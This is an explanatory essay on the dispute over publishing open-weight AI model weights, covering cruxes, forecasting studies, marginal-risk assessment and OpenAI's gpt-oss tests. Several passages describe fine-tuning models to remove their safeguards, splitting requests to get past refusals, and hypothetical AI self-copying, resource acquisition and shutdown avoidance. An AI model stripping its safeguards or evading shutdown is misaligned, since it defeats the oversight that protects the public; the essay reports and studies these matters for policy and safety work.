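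Seger and colleagues support liability for harms that a developer could reasonably have foreseen. They think an open developer bears a heavier burden because it has given up the means of limiting harm. They add that liability applies only after the damage is done, so governments also need rules that apply before release. These rules need not cover small developers directly, since few can afford to train the models in question. But many small companies build on weights that larger ones publish, and would lose them if the larger ones had to stop publishing.

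European lawmakers took the complaint seriously. Open Future's *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* notes that the final compromise on the EU's AI Act, reached days before the Stanford brief appeared, did not impose liability for later misuse or require developers to be licensed. In *Science* in October 2024, Bommasani and colleagues repeated their warning about uneven burdens.

### What each side conceded

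Seger and colleagues accept that openness has brought large net benefits to most software and AI development so far, and they call the sharing of models "a valuable practice in most cases". They also warn that companies might use safety as an excuse to gain an advantage over competitors, which many openness advocates suspect.

Bommasani and colleagues make their largest concession on sexual imagery. They write that open image generators make it much easier to produce child sexual abuse material and fake intimate pictures of real people, and that closed models have more effective safeguards against this. *Are open foundation models actually more risky than closed ones?*, a blog post about the brief, calls the quantity of such images vast. Bommasani and colleagues still oppose licensing. The licensing proposals covered models that take enormous computing power to train, and the image generators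 take far less.

Mozilla's signatories concede that open models carry risks, but they criticize tight proprietary control. Seger and colleagues want to withhold some models for a time and have outsiders share in the decision; they do not argue for tight proprietary control. A person could sign Mozilla's statement and accept Seger's conclusion without contradiction. In *A Third Way on AI*, Surman and François, whose names head the list of signatories, rejected a choice between unbridled optimism and existential fear.

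Later events also suggest that the two camps could work together. According to GovAI, Seger became director of digital policy at Demos, a British think tank. OpenMined's *Open Horizons* recounts that after a workshop in June 2024, Demos and Mozilla published a joint report on balanced approaches to openness.

### The disputed premises

The table sorts the disputed claims into factual, verbal and value disagreements. Where a premise mixed facts with values, it appears as separate claims.

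| Disputed premise | Who asserts it | Kind | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some models likely to appear soon could help people cause extreme harm | Restriction advocates | Factual | Testing what people can do with and without a model |
| Withholding weights buys enough time to prepare defences | Restriction advocates | Factual | Measuring how fast open models catch up and what defenders do meanwhile |
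| Publishing weights helps attackers more than defenders | Restriction advocates | Factual | Examining each threat separately |
| Structured access can give outside researchers what they need | Restriction advocates | Factual | Recording what access companies actually grant |
| Closed models' safeguards fail so often that secrecy adds little protection | Some openness advocates | Factual | Comparing misuse of closed and open models of similar ability |
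| Publishing weights takes power away from the largest companies | Openness advocates | Factual | Tracking who profits from open models and who depends on whom |
| Publishing weights "democratises" AI | Openness advocates | Verbal | Saying whether the word means freedom to use a model or a say in the rules |
| Withholding a few models amounts to "proprietary control" of AI | Some openness advocates | Verbal | Listing which models, for how long, and who decides |
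| While evidence is thin, developers should hold back | Restriction advocates | Values | Stating which mistake each side would rather risk |
| Spreading power is worth some added risk of misuse | Openness advocates | Values | Stating how much risk, and who would bear it |
| Rules may fairly cost open developers more than closed ones | Restriction advocates | Values | Looking for rules that reduce the extra cost |

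## Finding a crux and testing whether it matters

A list of disputed premises shows where two people differ, but not which premises are cruxes. To find the cruxes, each person imagines learning that a premise is false, one premise at a time, and says whether their conclusion would change. They then have to word each crux so that evidence could settle it, and estimate how much of their disagreement settling it would remove.

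### Double crux

The double crux exercise is a way for two people to do this together. CFAR's original essay starts from a claim that one person accepts and the other rejects, such as that schoolchildren should wear uniforms. The two look for a second claim that they also disagree about. The supporter would have to drop uniforms if the second claim turned out false, and the opponent would have to accept them if it turned out true. One candidate is that uniforms soften class distinctions by making it harder for pupils to judge each other by their clothes.

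The procedure goes roughly like this:

1. The pair define their terms and pick a specific case to argue about.
2. Each person writes down their own cruxes before hearing the other's.
3. They compare lists and look for a crux they share.
4. Each imagines the answer going against them and checks whether they would really change their mind.
5. If they still can't check the shared crux, they look for another one beneath it, until they reach something they can research.

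Suppose Ruth wants a developer to withhold a model's weights and Omar wants it to publish them. Ruth would drop her objection if the model's safeguards could survive attempts to remove them. Omar would support the release even if they couldn't, because he thinks the model adds little to what attackers can already do. Whether the safeguards would survive is therefore a crux for Ruth but not for Omar. They then ask whether the model without its safeguards would be much more help than a web search to a novice trying to make a pathogen. If it wouldn't, Ruth would accept the release, and if it would, Omar would oppose it. They now share a crux, and can discuss which test would settle it and how much extra help would count as "much more".

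CFAR counts finding a shared crux as progress even before anyone investigates it, because the two people now agree that their views depend on it. But the exercise is demanding, because both people have to accept that they might be wrong, assume good faith, believe that the question has a true answer, and want to know it. Some people also have no single crux. CFAR gives the example of someone with eight reasons for a belief, any five of which would be enough to support it.

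There is little evidence for the method. In its essay, CFAR relies on its own experience and asks readers to send in anecdotes. Sabien's later handbook version, *Double Crux*, is labelled "Preliminary/tentative". Dan, a CFAR staff member, listed disagreements that suit the exercise, including two founders deciding what their start-up should work on and two members of an online forum deciding whether to revive it or build a new one. People in these cases already share most of their goals, but restriction advocates and openness advocates may not.

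### Eight weeks of organised disagreement

The Forecasting Research Institute has tested a related approach with people who disagreed much more deeply. Its study was about AI risk in general, not open weights, but it measured how much each proposed crux mattered.

The study followed a tournament that the institute ran in 2022. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion barely changed the views of either the specialists, who were more worried about AI, or the generalists. Some readers suspected that the participants had not engaged with each other's arguments for long enough. The institute therefore organised an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents try to describe each other's views fairly and agree in advance what evidence would change their minds.

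*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports on an eight-week project in April and May 2023 with 11 people sceptical of AI risk and 11 concerned about it. The sceptics were nine superforecasters, who have unusually good records at predicting events, and two domain experts. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject well, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

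Participants argued on an online forum and held one-to-one video calls every two weeks. On each call, they had to summarise each other's views and then suggest cruxes. Together with the organisers, they came up with about 250 ideas. The organisers turned 33 of these into precise questions, nearly all with answers due by 2030, and asked for forecasts that took about ten minutes each. They chose a few questions for forecasts that took about an hour.

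The underlying question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover. Over eight weeks, the median forecast rose from 0.1% to 0.12% among sceptics and fell from 25% to 20% among concerned participants. Outside events contributed to this small convergence. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them cited how governments and the public had reacted to AI risk after GPT-4 came out.

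The two groups could summarise each other's best arguments well, so Rosenberg and colleagues doubt that misunderstanding was the main problem, though they add that there may be a deeper kind of understanding that takes longer to reach. Other adversarial collaborations have had mixed results too. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in them. About 34% reported that someone had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change and 41% said it was complicated.

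### Measuring what a crux is worth

Rosenberg and colleagues scored each candidate crux in two ways. One score, value of information, measures how much a person expects to learn about the main question from the answer to the crux. A question scores well if the answer would change the person's forecast a lot and the person is unsure what the answer will be. A question about an alarming event scores poorly if the person thinks the event is almost impossible.

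Value of discrimination measures how much closer two people can expect to be once they know the answer. If *p* is the chance that the answer is yes, the calculation is:

value of discrimination = gap now − [*p* × gap if yes + (1 − *p*) × gap if no]

The two people should end up closer together if the result is positive and further apart if it is negative. They may also disagree about *p*, so Rosenberg and colleagues combine the two estimates by taking the geometric mean of the odds.

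In an invented example, Ruth thinks there is a 10% chance that publishing the model leads to serious harm, and Omar thinks the chance is 1%. They consider testing whether the safeguards are durable. Ruth thinks there is a 30% chance that they are, and Omar thinks the chance is 50%, for a combined estimate of about 40%.

| | Ruth | Omar | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Today** | 10% | 1% | 9 points |
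| **If the safeguards prove durable** | 3% | 0.5% | 2.5 points |
| **If they do not** | 13% | 1.5% | 11.5 points |

The expected gap after the test is 0.4 × 2.5 + 0.6 × 11.5, or 7.9 points. The test would change Ruth's forecast a lot, but on average it would remove only 1.1 of the 9 points between them, and there is a 60% chance that it would leave them further apart.

The test narrows the gap so little because most of their disagreement isn't about whether the safeguards will fail. Even if both knew that they would, Ruth would still expect serious harm far more often than Omar. The test would close the whole gap, whatever it found, if they agreed that the risk was 12% without durable safeguards and 0.5% with them, and disagreed only about whether the safeguards would last. In that case, Ruth would reach about 10% by giving the safeguards an 83% chance of failing, and Omar would reach about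 1% by giving them a 4% chance.

Percentage points are the simplest way to show the idea, but Rosenberg and colleagues use a logarithmic scale, on which a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% can count for more than one from 15% to 18%. On that scale, the original test would remove about 18% of the disagreement between Ruth and Omar, compared with 12% in percentage points. They also express each score as a share of the highest possible score, which a person would get by learning the answer to the main question. By this measure, the safeguards test scores about 4% of the maximum for Ruth and about 2% for Omar.

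### What the best cruxes explained

The strongest shared crux in the study was whether METR (which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities) or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down in the real world. Of the 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant, 49 had some version of this question as their best crux. Yet for the median pair, answering it would close only about 5% of the gap between them.

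The forecasts of that pair, whom Rosenberg and colleagues call Blake and Yael, show why. Blake, a sceptic, put the chance of catastrophe at 0.2%, and Yael put it at 22.9%. If METR found the dangerous capabilities, Yael's forecast would rise to 30.5% and Blake's would hardly change, so the gap would widen. If METR did not find them, Yael's forecast would fall to 19.4%. Both thought this second outcome more likely, so the expected gap shrank by about one percentage point. That reduction came mostly from Yael becoming less worried if METR found nothing, rather than from both forecasters moving toward each other.

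Several popular topics turned out not to matter. The median member of each group would not change their forecast at all if they learned that the US government had required testing of AI systems before deployment, or that the US economy had grown by an average of 4% a year. Debating such questions could therefore leave both groups' beliefs about catastrophe unchanged.

Among questions that would be settled by 2030, the most informative for each group was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. The concerned participants would become much less worried if at least three of five named alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, halved their own estimates of the risk. The median sceptic would not react. Learning the answer was therefore expected to widen the gap within the median pair by about 10%. People looking for cruxes about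 open weights should avoid questions that only one side's experts can settle.

Better questions may exist. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues took another approach. They interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters to produce 75 questions, then scored the questions by value of information. Rosenberg and colleagues also point out that sceptics who start at 0.1% cannot coherently expect to move far. They can give at most a 10% chance to ending up at 1% or higher, because the average of their possible future forecasts has to equal their present one.

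The two groups agreed more about the distant future. Both thought it very likely that AI would outperform humans in most economically relevant kinds of thinking by 2100. The median sceptic gave a 30% chance, and the median concerned participant a 40% chance, that AI would cause extinction, a huge fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. But the concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics didn't expect this until 2450.

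They also disagreed about what counts as good evidence. Sceptics assumed the world usually changes slowly and distrusted long theoretical arguments, while concerned participants thought past rates of change were a poor guide to something as new as advanced AI. No question about a single event before 2030 could resolve this disagreement. A dialogue about one model's release might do better because it covers a shorter period and a narrower set of harms. But the same disagreement could reappear when openness advocates ask for evidence of observed harm and restriction advocates point to what a future model might do.

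The exact scores are uncertain because each group had 11 people, so many questions could have swapped places in the rankings by chance. Forecasts also changed with the time people spent on them. If AI had killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate incidents, the median concerned participant would have become more worried according to ten-minute forecasts, but less worried according to forecasts that took an hour. Concerned participants also often said that particular policies would not affect their forecasts much, but several lowered their forecasts when politicians began to pay attention. The finding that eight weeks of discussion changed little is much more reliable than the ranking of individual cruxes.

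### A joint text instead of forecasts

Opponents can also look for common ground by writing something together. In April 2025, two groups published widely read and very different accounts of the future of AI. *AI 2027* predicted that AI would transform the world within a decade, possibly through superintelligence. *AI as Normal Technology*, by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, predicted gradual economic growth like that brought by earlier technologies. Kapoor had also led the 2024 paper on the five properties of open-weight models.

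That November, five authors from the two groups published a joint article, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025). They write as "we" where they agree and describe each camp's view in turn where they do not. Each camp has to approve the description of its own view, so it is hard for either to caricature the other. The article also suggests a possible crux. *AI 2027* predicts that progress will speed up sharply around the time that AI systems automate AI research, and both groups could watch whether it does.

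A joint text takes less work than eight weeks of forecasting, and readers can use it without learning any new measures. But agreeing on a sentence does not show how much it matters to either side, and authors can often find wording that each reads differently. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, from the Normal Technology side, discusses why a middle ground between the two accounts is hard to find, and notes that it is hard to understand one worldview while committed to another. Writers of a joint text could reduce the problem by stating, next to each point of disagreement, what they would expect to see if they were wrong.

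### When the dispute is about values or interests

A crux can settle what to do even if it explains little of the gap between two people's forecasts. Suppose Ruth and Omar would both accept a release if the chance of serious harm were below 5%. At present she opposes it and he supports it. If the safeguards proved durable, her forecast would drop to 3% and they would agree on the release, although she would still think harm six times as likely as he does.

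Now suppose Ruth's limit is 2%, because she cares less than Omar about the benefits of open models. She would stay opposed even if the safeguards were durable, so the pair could spend a year testing them without getting closer to a decision. Their dispute is now partly about how much risk is acceptable. People with very different forecasts may also want the same rules. One sceptic in the institute's study thought a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity called for the same policy response as a 25% chance.

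It therefore helps to ask each person for two numbers, the risk they expect and the risk they would accept. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper on arguments about AI risk in a popular podcast, similarly separates moral premises from definitional, factual and causal ones. Double crux is suited to the factual and causal premises. It can reveal that two people weigh the benefits of openness differently, but CFAR's requirement that both believe the question has a true answer is harder to meet when the question is how much risk to accept for those benefits.

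Participants' interests can also keep them from revealing their cruxes. CFAR observes that people in ordinary arguments have a reason to hide what their beliefs rest on, because opponents could attack it. Companies that sell access to closed models, or that have built their business on open ones, also have a financial reason. A company's representative may know which test result would change their mind but have no authority to say so. Rosenberg and colleagues gave participants aliases in their report, and organisers of a dialogue on open weights could likewise let people speak for themselves instead of for their employers.

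Organisers can also ask each organisation to write down, before a test, which result would change its position and who could approve the change. If an organisation can't name such a result, the test is unlikely to settle the dispute. That alone doesn't prove bad faith, since the organisation may have several independent reasons for its view or may consider the decisive result very unlikely. But if it names a result, the test produces that result, and it then finds a new reason to keep its position, the others learn that the stated crux was not the real one.

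## Assessing marginal risk in six steps

Both sides have to agree on what a test measures before it can change anyone's mind, and in 2023 they often didn't. That autumn, *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues) described an experiment at MIT in which 17 people posed as bioterrorists and asked two versions of Meta's Llama 2 how to obtain the 1918 influenza virus. The standard version almost always refused, while a version fine-tuned for about $200 to remove its safeguards nearly always tried to help. In the one to three hours available, no participant gathered everything a real attacker would need, but one came close.

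Gopal and colleagues concluded that releasing the weights of more capable future models would enable more people to acquire such viruses. But participants could also search the web, and no group used the web alone, so the experiment could not show how much the model had added. Researchers at RAND and OpenAI later made that comparison. Kapoor and colleagues report that neither team found that people with a language model did significantly better than people with only the internet.

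The MIT experiment did measure the effect of removing the safeguards, since all but one participant found the altered version much more helpful than the standard one. This result is useful to someone who expects future models to provide information that is not on the web, but judging whether Llama 2 was dangerous in 2023 required a comparison with a search engine.

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, which Kapoor and colleagues released on 27 February 2024, sets out a procedure for such comparisons. They define marginal risk to include only intentional misuse.

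### Who wrote the paper

The paper grew out of a workshop in September 2023 and has 25 authors from 16 organisations. Sayash Kapoor of Princeton and Rishi Bommasani of Stanford led the work. Their co-authors included Stella Biderman and Aviya Skowron of EleutherAI, Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face, Joelle Pineau of Meta, Victor Storchan of Mozilla AI and Stefano Maffulli of the Open Source Initiative. Most of the others worked at universities.

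Restriction advocates had little part in it. The authors included nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, and nobody who had written Seger's paper. At least nine of the 25 had signed Mozilla's joint statement in favour of openness. Dawn Song of Berkeley had signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which ranks the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war but does not mention model weights. Biderman and Peter Cihon of GitHub, both authors, had commented on Seger's paper, and Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, commented on Kapoor's.

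The paper is therefore largely one side's proposal for how both sides should argue, but people well outside the group soon took up its central idea. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) noted a "high-level consensus" that people should judge the risks of openness by marginal risk. Yoshua Bengio, who led that report, had signed the extinction statement too. OpenAI's *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) judged the marginal risk of the company's gpt-oss models to be small, but urged developers to consider absolute risk as well.

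### The six steps

The method comes from threat modelling, which security engineers use to work out who might attack a system and how. Fraudulent email is a simple example.

1. Identify the threat. Researchers say what the misuse is, who would commit it and with what resources. "Fraud" is too broad, but a low-skilled criminal sending emails tailored to each victim is specific enough. A state-sponsored group would use other methods and needs its own analysis.
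2. Describe the existing risk. Criminals sent convincing emails before anyone released an open-weight model, so researchers need to know how much harm those emails already do.
3. Describe the existing defences. Email providers scan messages and the senders' network traffic, and operating systems warn users about malicious downloads.
4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. If the filters catch a fraudulent email whoever or whatever wrote it, a model that writes well adds little. If the model helps criminals get past the filters, it adds more.
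5. Ask how easily people can build new defences. Defenders will respond to a new risk, perhaps with the help of open models, so today's defences are only a starting point.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. The conclusion may depend on how fast models improve, how cheap they become to run, or how quickly criminals learn to use them.

The six steps help explain why people talk past each other. A researcher who reports that an open model gives accurate information about pandemic viruses has identified a threat. A critic who replies that the same information is online has described the existing risk. Both can be right, but neither has shown whether the model makes an attack more likely.

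The steps also cover the whole route from a model to a victim, so they can point to other places to intervene, such as the email filter. But the answer at the fourth step depends heavily on what the open model is compared with, because it may add a lot of risk relative to web search and very little relative to a closed model whose safeguards are easy to get around.

### Seven studies, six of them incomplete

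Kapoor and colleagues chose one earlier study for each of seven kinds of misuse and rated how fully the study covered each step. They give a reason for every rating, so readers can dispute each one.

| Kind of misuse | Threat | Existing risk | Existing defences | Marginal risk | New defences | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Personalised email fraud** | Full | Partial | None | None | Partial | None |
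| **Cyberattacks using malware** | Partial | None | Partial | None | Partial | None |
| **Disinformation** | Full | Partial | None | None | Partial | Full |
| **Biological weapons** | Full | None | Partial | None | None | None |
| **Voice-cloning fraud** | Full | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Full |
| **Sexual images made without consent** | Full | Partial | None | Partial | Partial | None |
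| **Child sexual abuse material** | Full | Full | Full | Full | Full | Full |

Most of the researchers described the threat clearly but did not make the comparison. Four of the seven studies contain no evidence of marginal risk by this standard. The disinformation study, for example, showed that language models make propaganda cheaper to write. It left out the cost of running fake accounts and avoiding moderators, which Kapoor and colleagues think is probably much larger. The biological weapons study was the MIT experiment.

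David Thiel and colleagues wrote the only complete study, on computer-generated images of child sexual abuse. They found that photorealistic generated images made up less than 1% of the abuse material on the forums they examined. They traced most of the generated images to Stable Diffusion, an open image model, and explained how a surge in such images would burden the moderators and police who search for real victims. They also described possible defences and the weaknesses of each. Their study shows that researchers can meet the standard, at least for a harm that has already begun.

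A study can be incomplete without being flawed. Kapoor and colleagues say only that the six studies, on their own, do not demonstrate that open-weight models increase the risk to society. They do not say that the six risks are small, and they warn that marginal risk could arise later even if there is little today.

How Kapoor and colleagues chose the studies also limits what their result means. One study cannot represent all the research on a kind of misuse, and they did not require a study to have compared open models with anything. For malware, they rated the paper by Seger and colleagues, a broad argument about future models, and their ratings apply only to its discussion of cybersecurity. The email and voice-cloning studies share authors with Seger's paper. So in three of the seven cases, a group made up largely of openness advocates was rating work by people associated with the argument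 for restriction.

A month later, 16 of the 25 authors joined five other people in a letter to the NTIA, published by Stanford's AI institute (Stanford HAI, 2024). They argued that the government should have substantial empirical evidence before imposing substantive requirements on developers. They made an exception for child sexual abuse material and other sexual images made without consent, where the risks already appeared significant.

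The letter goes further than the review of seven studies, which found that researchers had mostly not measured the marginal risk. It says who has to measure that risk before the rules change. Someone who favors restrictions could accept every rating in the table and still think the developer should provide the evidence, because nobody can undo a release.

Some supporters also wanted to limit the debate to existing models. In the Open Source Initiative's *New risk assessment framework offers clarity for open AI models*, Maffulli hoped the paper would ground discussion in "today's reality, rather than hypothetical, future scenarios". Seger and Gopal both argued about future models, so this limit would exclude their main claim without testing it. The method does not require the limit, since researchers can include a forecast of future capabilities among their stated assumptions and others can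 challenge it.

More than two years later, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which the Chinese organisation Concordia AI wrote with Z.ai, observes that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with existing alternatives.

### Finding flaws in software

Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to two cases and called both analyses preliminary. In one case, an attacker uses an open-weight model to find software flaws automatically. Writing malware is a separate threat that needs its own analysis, although people often group the two under cybersecurity.

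The attackers could be individuals, small groups or states. They already have an advantage because they need only one exploitable flaw, while defenders have to worry about all of them. Attackers also had automated tools long before language models. Fuzzing tools, for example, feed a program large amounts of unexpected input to see what makes it fail. Defenders can run the same tools first and fix what they find. They also pay outsiders to report flaws, and build systems in layers so that one flaw does not expose everything.

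On marginal risk, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that criminals had successfully used open models to find software flaws. Sellers on the dark web advertised tools for this, but it was unclear whether the tools relied on open models. Keeping models closed might not have helped much. When Kapoor and colleagues showed ChatGPT and Llama 2 the code behind a recently disclosed flaw, both models spotted the problem. ChatGPT's developer can see such a request, but cannot easily tell whether it comes from an attacker or a programmer trying to fix the code.

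New defences looked promising. Researchers had used language models to help a popular fuzzing tool test more of a program's code, and Google was using them to explain what malicious files do. Kapoor and colleagues expected such tools to favour defenders, who have better access to their own systems than intruders do, and they judged the marginal risk low.

That judgement depends on the assumptions listed in the last step: defenders keep better access to the leading tools, they invest in using them, and more capable models do not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. A bank may well meet the first two assumptions, but a small charity with no security staff may not. The third concerns models that did not exist in 2024, so a low rating from that year is not enough to decide whether to release a model in 2026.

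### Sexual images made without consent

The other case is the use of image models to make sexual pictures of real people without their consent. Individuals or online groups are usually responsible, and their targets include public figures and people they know. Some use the pictures for extortion.

This abuse is older than open-weight image models. People had long used Photoshop for it, and by 2020 users of a Telegram bot had made more than 100,000 sexualised images of women with simpler AI techniques. The existing defences were weak because the software ran on ordinary computers and was already widespread. Social media companies could limit the spread of the images, and the non-profit Stop NCII coordinated their removal across platforms.

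Here Kapoor and colleagues found clear evidence that open models had made the problem worse. Someone can fine-tune an open image model to produce pictures of a specific victim and then share it, and using the shared model takes much less skill than using Photoshop. Closed image models have stronger safeguards. Several incidents involving open models had already harmed people.

New defences looked difficult. Many of the models run on a phone or laptop, so stopping their spread is generally not feasible. Kapoor and colleagues still thought that authorities could and should act against models tailored for this abuse and against the distribution of the images. Lawmakers had proposed penalties, but people can share the images through anonymous or encrypted channels. Better safeguards on future models would not stop anyone from using the old ones. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk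 to be considerable.

The judgements differ because the two cases differ in how much the models added to earlier tools and how well defenders could respond. The five properties of open-weight models cannot by themselves explain the difference, since release is irreversible and hard to monitor in both cases. The second case also shows that a high marginal risk does not always justify withholding the next model. Open image models as a group had made this abuse much easier, but withholding one more would have done little while people could still use the existing ones.

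### What the method leaves out

Kapoor and colleagues say that their method is not enough to decide whether to release a model. It gives no way to weigh the benefits of a release against its marginal risk, and it does not count what society loses when a developer withholds a model. Someone who completes all six steps may know that a release would make fraud somewhat easier, but not whether cheaper medical software would justify the added fraud.

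The benefits also need better evidence. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has measured most of the economic benefits, and they ask competition regulators to do so. People may choose an open model for its quality, for example, rather than because its weights are public. Openness advocates who ask for evidence of marginal risk should therefore expect restriction advocates to ask for evidence of marginal benefit.

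The method starts by naming a threat, so it doesn't cover unknown risks. This omission matters more for open models than for closed ones because open release is permanent. The method also leaves out accidents, since the definition covers only intentional misuse. Concordia AI and Z.ai do include accidents, and note that a company can unintentionally weaken a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it on harmless data.

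The method also cannot make people cooperate, though it may reveal that they need to. To reduce sexual images made without consent, developers of open models would have to coordinate with social media companies and with sites such as CivitAI, where users share altered image models.

A footnote excludes "speculative AI takeover scenarios, which we do not consider here". This leaves out a main concern of many restriction advocates, some of whom oppose certain releases chiefly because they fear loss of control. Someone with that fear could accept that a model added nothing to the risk of fraud, cyberattacks or biological weapons and still oppose publishing its weights, so none of the paper's results bear on their crux.

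Researchers could not simply add takeover as an eighth kind of misuse. The method starts with a malicious person and their resources, but in a takeover the danger comes from the AI system itself. No takeover has happened, so researchers have no past cases from which to estimate the existing risk or judge defences. They also cannot wait for incidents, as they could with sexual images. Even a careful study of takeover would probably be rated incomplete, and researchers would learn little from that rating about how seriously to take the risk.

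The omission matters less to people who base their case on misuse, as Seger and colleagues mostly do. They describe models that copy themselves or acquire resources without permission as a "more speculative" danger.

Concordia AI and Z.ai also leave loss of control out of their list of risks from open release, but they explain why. They see no substantial evidence that publishing a model's weights makes loss of control more likely or more severe than releasing it through a closed service, and they promise to add the risk if such evidence appears. They would still suspend the release of any model that crossed their separate danger line for loss of control. Their reason is a claim about marginal risk, which restriction advocates can dispute by arguing, for example, that nobody could shut down every copy of an open model that began to behave dangerously.

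## Choosing the baseline for marginal risk

Two people who accept the six-step method can still reach opposite verdicts on a release. Marginal risk is the difference between the risk with the release and a baseline risk, and they may be using different baselines. Suppose a novice using a new open-weight model would succeed at a dangerous task 10% of the time. How much of that 10% counts as marginal risk depends on what the novice would have used otherwise.

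| What the novice would have used otherwise | Success rate | Added by the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Web search and no AI | 2% | 8 points |
| A closed model with its usual safeguards | 5% | 5 points |
| The best open-weight model already released | 9% | 1 point |
| A model the developer expects a rival to release soon | 12% | Nothing |

A restriction advocate and an openness advocate could agree on every number in the table and still reach different conclusions, because the first row shows a fivefold increase, which the restriction advocate looks at, and the third row, which the openness advocate looks at, shows hardly any change.

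### Four baselines

The world without AI is the most stable baseline. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes how to estimate it. Researchers use historical frequencies, past cases and expert judgement to estimate how likely each step of an attack would be without language models. They then estimate what the models add. This baseline shows how much AI has changed the risk, but it no longer describes the conditions attackers work in. It also works poorly for loss of control, a risk that doesn't exist without AI.

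Closed models as deployed are a more realistic alternative for an attacker today, but what an attacker can get from them is hard to measure because their safeguards work only some of the time. A developer will overstate its own model's added risk if it assumes that the closed model refuses every dangerous request, and understate it if it assumes that attackers always get past the refusals. This baseline therefore depends on how often closed safeguards fail, which the two sides dispute.

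Open models already released are a natural baseline for a single release decision, because nobody can withdraw them. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) accepts that comparing a new model with existing ones can be useful, but describes basing each open release on a comparison with the previous one as a "slippery slope."

The most permissive baseline is the models that rivals are expected to release. A developer can argue that the risk will arise anyway, but nobody can check the forecast when the release decision is made, and if it is wrong, the release creates a new danger. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) warns that each company might behave recklessly partly because it expects its competitors to.

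### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

OpenAI had to choose a baseline in 2025, when it prepared gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. Developers of open models had usually reported how often their models refused dangerous requests, which reveals little if anyone can train the refusals away. OpenAI therefore tested how dangerous it could make the larger gpt-oss model before publishing it, as *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes.

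The testers imagined an attacker with strong technical skills, relevant data and at least $1 million in computing power, who still could not train a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with harmful requests until it almost never refused. For biology, they then trained it to use a web browser and answer specialist questions, including finding errors that another model had planted in laboratory protocols. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 puzzles in which a player breaks into a practice system to find hidden text.

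OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out two questions. The first is whether an attacker could fine-tune the model to reach "High" capability, which in biology means giving novices meaningful extra help to create known biological threats. The second is whether releasing the model would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models.

For the second question, the testers compared gpt-oss with three Chinese open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had already judged to be below High. In biology, they used a version of o3 that did not refuse requests, to get an upper estimate of what an attacker could obtain by tricking the public version or splitting a harmful request into harmless parts.

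The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. In separate tests with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it scored about the same as o3 on average and roughly three to five points above DeepSeek's model. It was generally the strongest open model in biology, with a clear lead on one test of laboratory troubleshooting, but was worse than human experts at debugging protocols. In cybersecurity it scored no higher than o3 on any test, and neither model completed a simulated network attack without hints.

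OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss had not reached High capability. On most of the biology tests, another open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. OpenAI said the release might add a small amount of biological capability without significantly advancing the frontier, and that these findings contributed to its decision to publish the weights in August 2025.

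The choice of baseline made the release look safer. The ordinary version of o3 refuses many dangerous biology questions, so a model that answers almost all of them would have looked like a bigger change by comparison. OpenAI did not compare novices using gpt-oss with novices using only the web, so the tests could not measure how much risk the model added to a world without AI. The baseline also changed as new models came out. SecureBio's tests left out Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, which were released after it had finished its analysis.

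OpenAI put more emphasis on comparisons with existing technology than in earlier releases because it could do little once the model's weights were public. An advocate of restrictions could use the same fact to argue the opposite, that absolute danger should matter more when a developer cannot correct a mistake.

The measurements could be wrong in either direction. OpenAI did not fine-tune the rival models, so it probably underestimated what attackers could already do with them and overestimated what gpt-oss added. But its testers had limited training data, used simple tools, and did not try to restore the hazardous biology material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training, so a determined attacker might get more out of gpt-oss than they did.

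Asking whether a model reached High capability, as well as how it compared with other open models, gave some protection against a weak baseline. A model could do well on the comparison because another developer had already released an equally dangerous one, and only the question about High capability would reveal that. The testers gave this as a reason to consider absolute risk, warning that a series of open releases could reach High capability without any one of them making an obvious leap.

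### How small increases add up

Bengio and colleagues make the same objection to marginal risk in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. They present assessing marginal risk as one way to evaluate open-weight models, but warn that small increases in risk can add up to a large one even if each release looks acceptable.

Suppose a rule allows any release that raises risk by no more than 10% above its current level, and ten releases follow that each raise it by 5%. All ten are allowed, but together they raise risk by about 63% (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63). Five more would bring it to more than double its original level. The rule never blocks these releases because each one becomes part of the baseline for the next.

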